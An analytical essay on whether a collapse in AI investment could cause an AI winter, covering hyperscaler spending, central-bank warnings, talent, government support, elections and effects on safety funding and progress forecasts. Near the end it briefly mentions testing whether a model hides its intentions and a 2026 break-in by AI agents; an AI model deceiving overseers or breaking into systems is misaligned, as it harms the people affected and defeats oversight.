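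The comparison is too harsh in some ways. It leaves out what the hyperscalers earn from their own AI, such as Google's subscriptions, Microsoft's office assistant and the extra advertising Meta sells by using AI to choose what people see. They also rent computers to thousands of other businesses. Some of the $725 billion will pay for warehouses, ordinary cloud services and buildings that last for decades. These four companies made large profits before the AI boom, so unlike a start-up, they can absorb a bad investment.

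In other ways it is much too kind. Anthropic and OpenAI don't hand all their revenue to the hyperscalers, because they have other bills to pay, including salaries. The calculation also leaves out interest and all the spending by companies such as CoreWeave. Above all, it counts only one year of investment. If the four companies spend $725 billion every year, the annual cost rises as each new batch of equipment is added to the old:

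| Years of spending at $725 billion | Annual cost of equipment still in use |
|---|---|
| 1 | $145 billion |
| 2 | $290 billion |
| 3 | $435 billion |
| 4 | $580 billion |
| 5 | $725 billion |

Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue would have to double about 2.4 times to reach $725 billion, roughly Walmart's annual revenue. If it doubled every year, that would take until early 2029. Both companies have grown faster than that in 2026, but from a much lower starting point, and a company can't repeat the growth it gets from its first users. Spending is also likely to rise. Realtid's *ECB varnar* reports that the ECB expects big American technology companies to have invested a total of $5.5 trillion by 2030.

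The boom can pay for itself if revenue keeps doubling for two or three more years, but probably can't if growth slows a lot in 2027. Investors disagree about which is more likely, and a single quarter of good or bad news could move share prices sharply.

### What official bodies are warning about

The Bank of England, the ECB and the IMF all published warnings about AI finance in the autumn, but none of them predicts an AI winter. Their job is to identify what could damage banks, governments and households, so they would warn about a crash even if it had only a one in ten chance of happening.

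The IMF published its report on 13 October. Vamvakidis and Wu of the IMF name a fall in AI shares as one of three main dangers, alongside rising government borrowing costs and cyberattacks. They worry that if prices fall, investors who borrowed to buy AI shares will have to sell, pushing prices down further. Realtid's report on the IMF gives the example of the hedge fund Situational Awareness, which lost money in July on AI investments it had made with borrowed money and had to sell some of them. The IMF also sees growing evidence that AI may need less investment than people expected, or bring smaller economic gains.

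These two possibilities would hurt investors in similar ways but have opposite effects on the technology. If AI brings smaller gains than companies hoped, progress may well slow as customers lose interest. If AI becomes cheaper to build, owners of expensive data centres could lose a lot of money while more people than ever develop powerful models.

The ECB's *Financial Stability Review*, published on 18 November 2026, concludes that circular financing makes it hard to tell how much real demand there is, and that share prices depend on very ambitious profit expectations. Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026) reports that the ECB compares the boom with the years before the crash of 2000. According to Realtid, the ECB also mentions the American housing bubble of the 2000s but doesn't call AI a bubble. The ECB expects companies to raise about $212 billion from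 new share offerings in the United States in 2026, up from about $44 billion in 2025, and notes that such waves have often come just before or during a market peak.

However, the ECB does not think banks have enough money in AI for a fall to harm them seriously, although they could lose money through their links with investment funds. This is an important difference from 2008, when the banks were in danger and stopped lending to almost everyone. Lagarde (2026), the ECB's president, told members of the European Parliament on 6 November that investors in the euro area had bought the hyperscalers' new bonds without difficulty. The hyperscalers had to pay more to borrow, but the effect on other companies was small and temporary.

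The most recent assessment is the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November. It describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says this makes trouble in one market more likely to spread to others. The Bank expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, over twice the 2025 total, and thinks AI companies will need still more money in 2027. It also suggests that their borrowing is large enough to push up interest rates for everyone else. Some funds that lend privately to companies have become more selective about data centres, according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026).

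The Bank also reports that the autumn fall in AI shares had little effect on other markets, as it had found after a fall in July. The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns* reported its warning at the end of September that a "sharper correction" than July's was possible. AI shares fell heavily again within weeks. The financial system coped, which is mildly reassuring, but prices had not fallen far enough to test many of the guarantees and leases that worry the Bank most.

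If a worse fall came, governments and central banks would find it harder to help than in the past. Vamvakidis and Wu point out that government debt is high and inflation is rising again. Central banks usually cut interest rates in a crash, but 14 of the 33 large central banks that the IMF follows raised theirs between the spring and October. AI companies that need to refinance their loans will probably pay more, even if nothing else goes wrong.

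### Telling a correction from a funding collapse

In a correction, investors value AI companies less but go on financing them, whereas in a funding collapse they stop. Share prices fall in both, so lending, spending plans and revenue are more useful for telling them apart:

| Indicator | In a correction | In a funding collapse | Evidence by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowing by strong companies | They pay more, but their bonds sell | They cancel bond sales for lack of buyers | Hyperscalers sold over $300 billion of bonds and paid higher rates |
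| Borrowing by weak companies | A few go bankrupt | Lenders refuse even projects with reliable tenants | CoreWeave's yield passed 16%, and some private lenders became choosier |
| Capital expenditure | Grows more slowly, or dips for a year | Falls steeply for several years | Four companies planned $725 billion, up 77% |
| Chip sales | Grow more slowly | Fall, and buyers try to escape their contracts | Nvidia's revenue rose 103% |
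| AI companies' revenue | Keeps growing | Stops growing while large bills fall due | Anthropic earned more in the third quarter than in the first half |
| Venture funding | The largest deals shrink | Small companies can't raise money either | The quarterly total fell 57% from an unusually high start |

Only the figures for weak borrowers and venture funding suggest a collapse, and both have milder explanations. Strong companies could still raise money in the worst week of the autumn. While Nasdaq companies were losing $4 trillion in value, Anthropic sold its shares, and Business Standard reports that SpaceX borrowed $32 billion to pay for access to chips. The events up to 26 November were therefore a correction, and a severe one for companies that only do AI.

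However, borrowing costs are the first of these indicators to show trouble, well before chip sales and revenue. Those change last because companies keep delivering what customers ordered when they were more confident. Realtid reports that investors already want a higher return on hyperscalers' bonds than on those of other companies with the same credit rating, particularly on long-term bonds. The ECB thinks this may mean that investors consider the ratings too generous. If so, doubts have spread beyond CoreWeave to some of the richest companies in the world, but so far only enough to make borrowing more expensive.

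Even a large crash could also spare parts of the industry. Minevich expects many half-empty or bankrupt data centres between 2028 and 2031, but he remains optimistic about AI over the long run. He compares the data centres to the fibre-optic cables that telephone companies laid in the late 1990s. Many of those companies failed and their investors lost vast sums, but the cables carried the internet traffic of the next decade. AI chips bought from a bankrupt owner would be less useful, because a cable still works well after ten years and a chip is usually out of date by then.

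The four hyperscalers might keep a funding collapse from lasting long enough to become an AI winter, because they could still pay for some research with income from advertising, retail and software. Symbolics and the other Lisp companies of the 1980s could not do that. Smaller AI companies today have no such income either, though a government might rescue them. The next important evidence will be the hyperscalers' spending plans for 2027, since they usually announce their plans for the year in January and February. A second year of rapid growth in spending would make a collapse in 2027 unlikely, but it would also increase the costs that revenue has to cover later. A deep cut by two or more hyperscalers would be the clearest sign yet that the correction was turning into something worse.

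## Whether talent and national security would prevent a winter

Companies and private investors pay for most of the AI boom, and they could lose interest quickly. People who doubt that another AI winter is possible often answer that the field has far more skilled researchers than in the 1980s, and that governments think they must not let a rival win. Both of these supports are much bigger than they were before the last winter, but the private spending they would have to replace is also much bigger.

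### The size of the field

The talent argument is that skilled people will keep finding better methods even if budgets shrink, and that their discoveries will bring investors back before progress stalls for long.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts about 220,500 AI authors and inventors in the United States. Its figures for 21 countries, which leave out China, add up to about 523,000. In 1978 the main society for AI researchers had 3,500 members. The two counts measure different things, but the field has clearly grown enormously.

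The number of AI papers in computer science rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024. Even if a winter cut that number by 60%, researchers would still publish about as many papers as in 2013, the year after AlexNet started the present boom. Paper counts are a crude measure because they include many minor papers, but a field this large is very unlikely to disappear.

The supply of graduates would also take time to fall. In the United States, the number of master's graduates in AI software and related subjects rose 82% between 2022 and 2024. Stanford HAI reports that enrolment in computer science at four-year universities fell 11% between 2024 and 2025, as entry-level programming jobs became harder to find. Students who enrolled during the boom will keep graduating for several years, whatever happens to AI companies.

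### Universities write the papers and companies build the models

Among AI papers from 2024 whose origin is known, universities produced 68% and companies 11%. But companies dominate model building. They made 87 of the 95 models on Epoch AI's hand-picked list of notable models for 2025, including 19 from OpenAI, while universities made one.

Most researchers who publish papers would keep their jobs if private funding collapsed, because universities and governments employ them. The collapse would most hurt the people who build the strongest models.

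New AI specialists have recently become a little less dependent on companies for jobs. Among new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who went into industry, academia or government, the share going into industry fell from 77% in 2022 to 65% in 2024. The number joining universities rose from 79 to 145, while the number joining companies barely changed, from 280 to 288. These numbers are small, but they are evidence against the common belief that universities are losing their AI researchers to companies.

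Pay at the top of the field has risen far above what universities can match. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times reported that summer that Meta had hired a 24-year-old researcher for about $250 million over four years. Such offers show that companies believe the best people are scarce. They also depend on the boom, because technology companies pay much of these packages in shares, which lose value in a downturn, when a company most needs to keep its staff.

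### Would the researchers stay in the field?

Talent can sustain a field through a downturn because knowledge costs little to maintain. During the last winter, researchers kept developing neural networks and speech recognition under other names and with little money. Skilled people can also make up for some missing equipment. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). A non-profit institute achieved this partly by carefully choosing and cleaning the training data. Researchers with less money would have good reason to do more of this work.

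But people who work at a few companies may scatter when those companies run out of money. Building a leading model takes a large team and thousands of chips, and a university that hired one member of the team could supply neither. The four hyperscalers plan $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, or about $1.4 million for each of the 523,000 people in Stanford HAI's count. Much of the equipment serves customers rather than researchers, but the figure roughly shows how much the work now depends on capital.

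Companies have also become more secretive, so more of what they know would be lost if their teams broke up. In 2025 developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without the code used to train them. Companies contributed to 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022, but only six of the top 100 from 2024.

In a downturn, the United States could lose AI researchers even if the world as a whole did not. About 67% of those who earned AI software master's degrees there in 2024, and 55% of new PhDs, were not US residents. A foreign employee on the most common skilled-worker visa who loses a job usually has 60 days to find another or leave the country. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has also fallen 89% since 2017, with most of the fall in the past year. Laid-off researchers might continue their work in Canada, Europe or India, which would weaken American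 companies more than the field as a whole.

### What governments have done so far

The national-security argument is that the United States and China will both fund AI if private investors do not, because AI promises large military and economic advantages and each country fears the other will get them first.

The US government has been willing to give up chip sales for security. Since October 2022 it has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, though its policy has gone back and forth. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang lobbied for months until the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 chips. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped,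 and Nvidia says it has since halted its H200 shipments. In November the department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in data centres abroad. Members of both parties also tried to add tighter chip controls to the annual defence bill.

Export controls show that officials think AI matters, but the controls would not support the industry in a downturn. They reduce Nvidia's sales, and that loss would hurt most when other customers were cutting orders. The government could lift the controls to help Nvidia, but it would give up the security they are meant to provide.

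Direct government payments have been small. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The combined maximum of $800 million is about 0.1% of the hyperscalers' planned spending for 2026. In November 2025 President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission. He directed the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and data and use them to train AI for science, but the order set no budget for this work.

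China's government has spent more. Quartz reports an estimate that official "guidance funds" have put $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000. Private investors put $12.4 billion into Chinese AI in 2025, compared with $285.9 billion in the United States. China's leaders can also direct state banks and state-owned companies to lend and buy, so state support could exceed $184 billion. If American investors pulled out, Chinese programmes would probably continue, and American officials would feel pressure to respond.

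However, China's record also weakens the argument for rescuing the American build-out. In March 2026 the best Chinese model was only 2.7 percentage points behind Anthropic's best, despite the gap in investment. An official might conclude from this that the United States could keep up with China for much less than $725 billion a year.

The rivalry could also ease. Axios reported that after Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence. Four days later, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and neither agreement pays for research. If the talks ever led both countries to slow AI development, each would have less reason to subsidise it for fear of the other.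 Trump has said, however, that he will not "stifle" the industry.

### How the sums compare

| Public money | Amount | Compared with $725 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Four Defense Department contracts, July 2025, at most | $0.8 billion | 0.1% |
| US government's purchase of Intel shares, August 2025 | $8.9 billion | 1.2% |
| Chinese guidance funds' investment in AI firms since 2000 | $184 billion | 25% |
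| American rescue of the financial system, as authorised in 2008 | $700 billion | 97% |

The sums cover different periods, and the last one would be considerably larger in today's prices. Even so, a government that wanted to replace the hyperscalers' spending would need a programme comparable in size to the 2008 rescue every year.

Keeping research going would cost far less. The $0.8 billion in the first row would pay 2,000 researchers $400,000 each for a year. In a crash, governments could also rent or buy computing power cheaply from bankrupt data-centre owners. But they might still choose not to fund the research. DARPA cut AI funding in 1987 despite the rivalry with Japan.

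### Would the government rescue the industry?

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government might provide a "backstop", a guarantee that would make it easier and cheaper to borrow for chips. She quickly withdrew the remark. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, replied that there would be no federal bailout, because other leading companies would take the place of any that failed. Altman also rejected guarantees for OpenAI. He said the market would deal with it if the company's bets went wrong.

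The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* points out that OpenAI had nevertheless asked the White House in a letter for "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees" to expand industrial capacity. Altman said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States. Guaranteeing a factory's loans is different from guaranteeing OpenAI's own debts, but it would still shift some of the boom's risk to taxpayers.

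Sacks's answer works best if one company fails by itself, so it is less convincing now that circular financing has tied so many AI companies together.

OpenAI has since discussed giving the government a 5% stake, worth nearly $43 billion, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. Altman wants his rivals to contribute the same share to a public fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil. OpenAI would receive no money for its shares, so this would not be a rescue, but The Decoder warns that a government that owned part of an AI company would have a reason to save it.

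Trump intervened more directly at Nvidia. Lau and colleagues report that on 17 November 2026, five days after Huang resigned, the board said it did not intend to bring him back. Trump and Vice President JD Vance then pressed the directors, and by 23 November Huang was chief executive again and Nvidia's shares had soared. Common Dreams' *'Too Big to Fail'?* (2026) reports that critics saw this as the first government bailout of the AI industry. "Bailout" is an exaggeration, since Nvidia was still highly profitable and received no public money. But a president who intervened to reinstate a chipmaker's chief executive might well act if a major AI company were about to fail.

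The government can help the AI industry without an obvious bailout. In *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) use the law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and credit guarantees, and covert ones, such as tax relief, looser rules and protection from competition. They class a permitting bill that the Senate passed in November as covert because it would make data centres easier to build. They add that financial regulators have signalled an exemption from some rules for certain data-centre debt, and that on 12 November the White House urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents.

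Their article is an opinion piece, and some of these measures have purposes other than saving AI companies. Officials also disagree with one another. In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that AI laboratories should not get a liability exemption, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. Looser rules help a company build and borrow more easily, but they can't supply customers, so they would be of little use if demand for AI fell sharply.

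Many politicians have promised to refuse an overt bailout. On 29 October the House Democrats Greg Casar and Maxine Waters introduced a resolution against rescuing insolvent AI firms, which would also rule out emergency lending. Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026) reports that Senator Schiff planned a similar one. Some conservatives agree. Horowitz's *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* argues that national security must not become a justification for unlimited support to companies that borrowed too much.

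Such promises are weak evidence about what Congress would do in a crisis. The resolutions have no legal force, and Congress has changed its mind under pressure before. On 29 September 2008 the House voted down the bank rescue and share prices plunged. Four days later the House passed an amended version. An AI crash might create less pressure, because banks seem to have less at stake than they did in 2008. The government would have a much stronger reason to rescue a company the armed forces relied on than to save the owners of half-finished data centres.

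### When security and politics hold AI back

A government that cares about AI may also stop companies from selling it. In early 2026 the Defense Department told Anthropic to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic, which had won one of the four defence contracts the previous summer, refused. The department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which is a serious penalty for a defence contractor.

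*The AI bubble, the bills, and the bans* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department went further in June and ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its most capable models, Mythos and Fable 5. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones quickly enough, so it took both models offline for everyone. The damage did not last, because the company released an updated Fable in September. But investors learned that a single order could suddenly stop sales of a company's best products.

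Voters are a more lasting obstacle. The backlash against data centres began largely with electricity bills. The Associated Press's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) reports that Democrats won two seats on Georgia's utility commission in November 2025, after the typical household's bill had gone up on six occasions in two years. Data centres were only one cause of the increases, along with grid repairs and protection against extreme weather.

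A year later, the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. The Associated Press's *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026) cites a count in which 32 of 34 winning candidates for governor supported stronger regulation of data centres, and 12 of them supported bans or moratoriums. The winners included new Democratic governors in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where companies are building many data centres.

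It is harder to say how much AI influenced the result. International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* reports an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The Associated Press says data centres weren't among the top issues for most voters. Both can be true, since a voter can call several issues major and still care most about prices. In local votes, 44 of 47 ballot measures to restrict data centres passed, with 77% support, according to figures from the advocacy group More Perfect Union that Slade, Stockton and colleagues report in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*. But fewer than 270,000 people voted on these measures, mostly in places where opponents had already organised.

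The industry's money did little to change this. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Elon Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, who lost nearly every statewide race. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two largest AI campaign networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries and then largely withdrew. One network, with money from OpenAI's president, opposed strict regulation, while the other, with money from Anthropic, wanted more of it.

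Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of the data-centre capacity planned in the United States. CoreWeave's shares fell about 9% the day after the election. A moratorium could ruin a company that has borrowed to build a data centre it then can't open. But it would also make existing data centres more valuable by limiting new supply, and it would slow the spending that worries central banks. Companies could also build in other states or abroad, so a ban in Texas would not remove the state's full share from the world's supply.

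Some politicians want to restrict the technology itself. Common Dreams' *Amid Urgent Demand for Oversight, Analysis Details 105 US Lawmakers Personally Invested* describes a bill by Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator exists. Lau and colleagues mention a milder proposal to make companies disclose and audit recursive self-improvement. Trump can veto either, and the Democrats don't have the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. A pause would be a deliberate slowdown, not an AI winter, but it could still frighten investors enough that spending falls.

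### What could survive a fall in spending

Talent and national security would probably keep AI research going. Universities would still employ most of the people who write papers, and neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to abandon a technology it considers vital to its defence. But researchers cannot sustain the build-out, and governments have shown no sign of being willing to pay for it.

Suppose the hyperscalers cut their spending by 80%, from $725 billion to $145 billion, and the American government responded by spending $20 billion a year on AI. That would be 25 times the maximum value of the four defence contracts combined, but total spending would still fall by 77%. If it stayed that low for years and interest in the field fell too, most people would call it an AI winter, even though $20 billion a year could support a great deal of research. A larger share of AI research would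 happen in national laboratories and military projects, where outsiders would find it harder to see what researchers were building.

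## What a funding collapse would do to the risk

If investors and lenders stopped funding AI, companies would train fewer new models, but the existing ones would not disappear. A trained model is a file of numbers that costs almost nothing to store. Some developers have published theirs for anyone to download, and nobody can recall those copies. Thousands of papers describe the methods for training more. A collapse would delay the development of more dangerous systems, but it would not make today's systems any safer.

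### What would be left to buy

After the dot-com crash of 2000, new companies bought optical fibre cheaply and used it for decades. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) cites Mihir Kshirsagar, a technology policy specialist at Princeton, who doubts that AI chips would be as useful, because they soon go out of date and wear out under heavy use. He argues that a glut of three-year-old chips would not help newcomers challenge the largest technology companies, which could still afford the latest hardware.

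Old chips could still be useful for research after a crash. A commenter on the forum post *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* predicts that computing power would stay cheap for at least three years, until the chips failed. This worries the commenter because many of the remaining researchers would have decided that scaling up today's kind of model was a dead end, and they could use the cheap computing power to look for a better kind.

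Computing power could therefore take years to fall after spending does. A laboratory whose budget halved could rent about 1.7 times as many chips as before if rental prices fell by 70% (0.5 ÷ 0.3). After a crash, the chips' owners would have too few paying customers, but the chips would still do their job well, unlike the Lisp machines of the 1980s, which cheaper workstations had made obsolete.

The electricity supply, like the fibre, may stay useful for longer than the chips. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that American utilities were expected to invest $1.4 trillion in power plants, lines and other equipment between 2025 and 2030. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School thinks much of the local equipment would be unnecessary if many data centres closed, but other customers could use the power plants, and long-distance lines would be useful in many scenarios. A company that returned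 to AI ten years later could build faster because the power would already be there.

### Recession and the balance with China

The economist Paul Krugman wrote in November 2026 that if AI is a bubble, which he leaves open, and it bursts, a recession will almost surely follow. He is unsure how deep it would be, but leans towards one worse than the slump after the 1990s technology boom. He expects a painfully slow recovery, with high unemployment for several years, even if the recession is mild. A government dealing with high unemployment would have less money and attention for AI safety, though it might also have less patience with AI companies.

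American companies would probably suffer more than Chinese ones. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) describes a scenario in which American developers cut staff, raise prices and rely more on military contracts. Chinese developers, which have more varied funding and concentrate on cheap, open models, could then win customers in poorer countries. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that China is less exposed because its policy favours using AI in factories, logistics and public services over building the most advanced models for their own sake.

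Chatham House describes this scenario as one hypothetical future. It relied on a claim that language models were reaching a plateau, which measurements from 2026 do not support. But poor profits could still cause a crash even without a plateau.

The effect on existential risk is hard to predict. If Chinese developers continued to favour practical uses, the most capable models might improve more slowly everywhere. But American officials who saw their country's lead shrinking would be less willing to accept limits on the remaining developers. Chatham House expects the two countries' rules to diverge further, with America focusing on military uses and China on civilian ones, which would make an agreement on dangerous systems harder.

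### How less computing power slows progress

Computing power contributes to AI progress in two ways. Companies use it to train models, and researchers use it for experiments that lead to better algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, combined the two in a model of METR's time horizon. In simplified form:

time horizon = constant × (A × C)^0.454

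C is the computing power used for training, and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. Doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. With the same algorithms, ten times as much computing power makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated the exponent by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family used much the same algorithms, so differences in their horizons mostly reflected computing power. The fit was good, but the researchers don't consider results from two families decisive, and there were signs that the gains shrink as models get larger.

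They also estimate that algorithms became about 3.5 times as efficient each year, with a range of about 2 to 37 times. They cite growth in training compute of four to five times a year. If it was 4.5 times, better algorithms account for about 45% of the combined growth, measured in doublings. Progress might then continue at nearly half speed if computing power stopped growing, but only if algorithms kept improving at the same rate.

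In the model, however, better algorithms also depend on computing power, because researchers need it for experiments. If computing power stopped growing, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would take longer than the last. In the long run, if computing power doubles half as often, the time horizon also doubles half as often. When the model also includes human researchers, halving the growth of computing power slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

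The rule gives a rough estimate of the delay. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a one-month horizon (about 167 working hours) takes about 3.4 doublings. The table is based on the assumption that computing power now grows 4.5-fold a year and the horizon doubles every four months.

| Growth in computing power | Doubling time | Time from 16 hours to one month |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold a year | 4 months | 14 months |
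| 2.4-fold a year | 7 months | 24 months |
| 1.5-fold a year | 14 months | 47 months |

The slowest case delays the one-month horizon by nearly three years, even with computing power still growing 50% a year. A severe collapse could stop that growth, at least once the cheap chips wore out, making the delay much longer. But the present trend may not continue even if funding does, and a one-month horizon is not itself dangerous.

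Whitfill and colleagues also made a forecast using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. In the forecast, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after spending growth has slowed. The forecast started from a seven-month doubling time, and horizons have grown faster since, so its dates are probably too late and its delays too long. If larger models bring shrinking gains, the delays would lengthen again.

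The model assumes that computing power, rather than researchers' labour, limits the search for better algorithms, which rules out an intelligence explosion from software alone. If AI systems could keep finding better algorithms without more chips, progress could speed up during a financial crash. METR's estimate that AI has already sped up Anthropic's work makes this possibility harder to dismiss than it was in 2025. But AI systems doing research also need chips to run on, and would compete for those chips with their own experiments.

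### Would safety research use the extra time?

A delay reduces the risk only if people use it well, for example to finish research that has fallen behind the models, pass laws and train inspectors. A collapse might also leave fewer companies racing each other. A reply to *if ai is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, suggests that many AI researchers who lost their jobs could move into safety work.

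Safety researchers would still need funding. The amount of safety work done before dangerous AI arrives is roughly the work done each year multiplied by the number of years. If the horizon's doubling time rose from four months to seven, the wait would be 75% longer, so yearly safety work could fall by up to 43% without reducing the total. At a 14-month doubling time, it could fall by up to 71%. This calculation treats every year's work as equally useful, which makes a collapse look better for safety than it would be, because some safety research needs access to the newest models and enough computing power to study them.

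Much of the money for this work depends on technology shares. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* traces the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, to the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving admits that it supplies a large share of philanthropic funding for AI safety. It is also Transformer's main funder, as Transformer discloses. Facebook's parent company, Meta, is now one of the four hyperscalers that spend the most on AI.

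The next large source of money is even more exposed to a crash. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. Transformer estimated these shares at $37.8 billion based on Anthropic's February valuation, and AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) puts them at $112 billion at the November offer price. Their value tripled in nine months as the company's value rose, and it could shrink as quickly. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so a crash before then would reduce what they could give.

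Other donations depend on the same share price. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund and promised to match employees' gifts with more shares. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says the money is likely to reach AI safety groups and organisations linked to effective altruism. But the fund's first commitment was $200 million to study AI's effect on workers.

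Even a severe crash might not leave safety groups poorer than they are now. If Anthropic's shares fell by 80%, the founders' pledges would still be worth about $22 billion, compared with the little over $8 billion that Coefficient Giving has directed to all its causes since 2014. But the pledges are not legally binding, and much of the money may go to global health or animal welfare. The more immediate danger is that organisations hire people based on the gifts they expect and then receive less.

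Something similar happened in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and its charitable fund could not pay grants it had promised. Administrators also took back some of the money it had already given. Jeff Kaufman, who works on biosecurity and has written about Anthropic's likely donations, told Transformer that gifts of legitimately earned Anthropic shares would not be taken back, even if the whole industry collapsed. A crash would still reduce future gifts.

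Donors who hold AI shares tend to have the most to give when AI is advancing quickly and safety work is most urgent, and the least when progress has slowed. This pattern breaks if shares crash for a reason that doesn't slow the technology, such as AI becoming much cheaper to build.

Losing some of this money might even make the field more independent. Transformer quotes critics who expect donors from AI companies to favour groups whose work suits the industry. Campaigners for a halt to AI development expected little from Anthropic's staff, so they would lose less in a crash than groups that work closely with the companies.

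### Politics after a crash

In *Bubble Politics*, Anton Leicht expects the leading developers to survive a burst bubble and AI progress to continue, but he is more worried about AI policy. People who work on it have earned politicians' trust by correctly predicting that AI would advance faster than expected. If share prices collapsed, politicians might conclude that these people had been wrong all along, even if the models were still improving. Laws against catastrophic risks would suffer most because they depend on the belief that AI will become extremely powerful.

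Leicht advises advocates who have relied heavily on optimistic forecasts to keep quiet for a while after a crash. It might be accurate to say that they had predicted better models, not higher share prices, but he thinks this would only remind people of what they used to say. His advice may protect their reputations, but it would leave fewer people arguing for safety laws in the years when a delay gave governments time to pass them.

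Others see a crash as an opportunity. In a discussion of *if ai is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a participant proposes using public anger and reduced industry lobbying to pass controls on large models and negotiate international treaties. Companies short of money would have less to spend on lobbying. But they could argue that new rules would put them out of business, and a government trying to save jobs might listen.

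Both outcomes could happen at once, because public anger at AI companies need not lead to laws about existential risk. Voters who had lost savings and paid higher electricity bills might want limits on data centres and a ban on bailouts. Those measures could slow AI, but they would not require anyone to test whether a model hides its intentions. After the incidents of 2026, advocates have better evidence than Leicht had when he wrote his essay, since a break-in by AI agents remains alarming whatever happens to share prices. His worry therefore seems somewhat too pessimistic, though politicians could still lose interest if years passed without another serious incident.

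### Pressure on the surviving companies

A company that might run out of money has a strong reason to release a model early and to cut work that brings in no revenue. Safety research is an obvious candidate for cuts, although some of it also makes products more reliable.

AI companies have already weakened their promises in much better times. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports that in early 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it thought its models were unsafe. Co-founder Jared Kaplan said the company had hoped such commitments would lead to a treaty or legislation, but they had not. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise the original policy, said the promise had created pressure to understate models' capabilities in internal risk assessments. A company close to bankruptcy would feel that pressure much more strongly.

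The hyperscalers have other income and could buy the data centres and hire the researchers of developers that failed. A company with no close rival would have less reason to hurry. Regulators could more easily watch three developers than a dozen, and the three could more easily agree on precautions. They would also have more power between them, and if they turned to military contracts, outsiders would see less of their work.

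### When the money comes back

Research would continue during a winter, as it did in the 1990s, so the first company to raise a lot of money afterwards could make several years' progress in one step. Suppose that during a five-year winter chips gave 40% more computation per dollar each year, and algorithms became twice as efficient each year. These rates are invented for illustration, but the second is well below the 3.5-fold rate that Whitfill and colleagues estimate for recent years. The same budget would then buy about 5.4 times as much computing power, and algorithms would be 32 times as efficient:

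5.4 × 32 ≈ 172

172^0.454 ≈ 10

If nobody could afford a large training run during the winter, the first one afterward could make the time horizon about ten times as long, roughly the jump from 16 hours to a month. At a four-month doubling time, the same jump takes 14 months and several generations of models, and people can study each generation before the next arrives. After a winter, safety researchers might have to deal with the whole jump at once.

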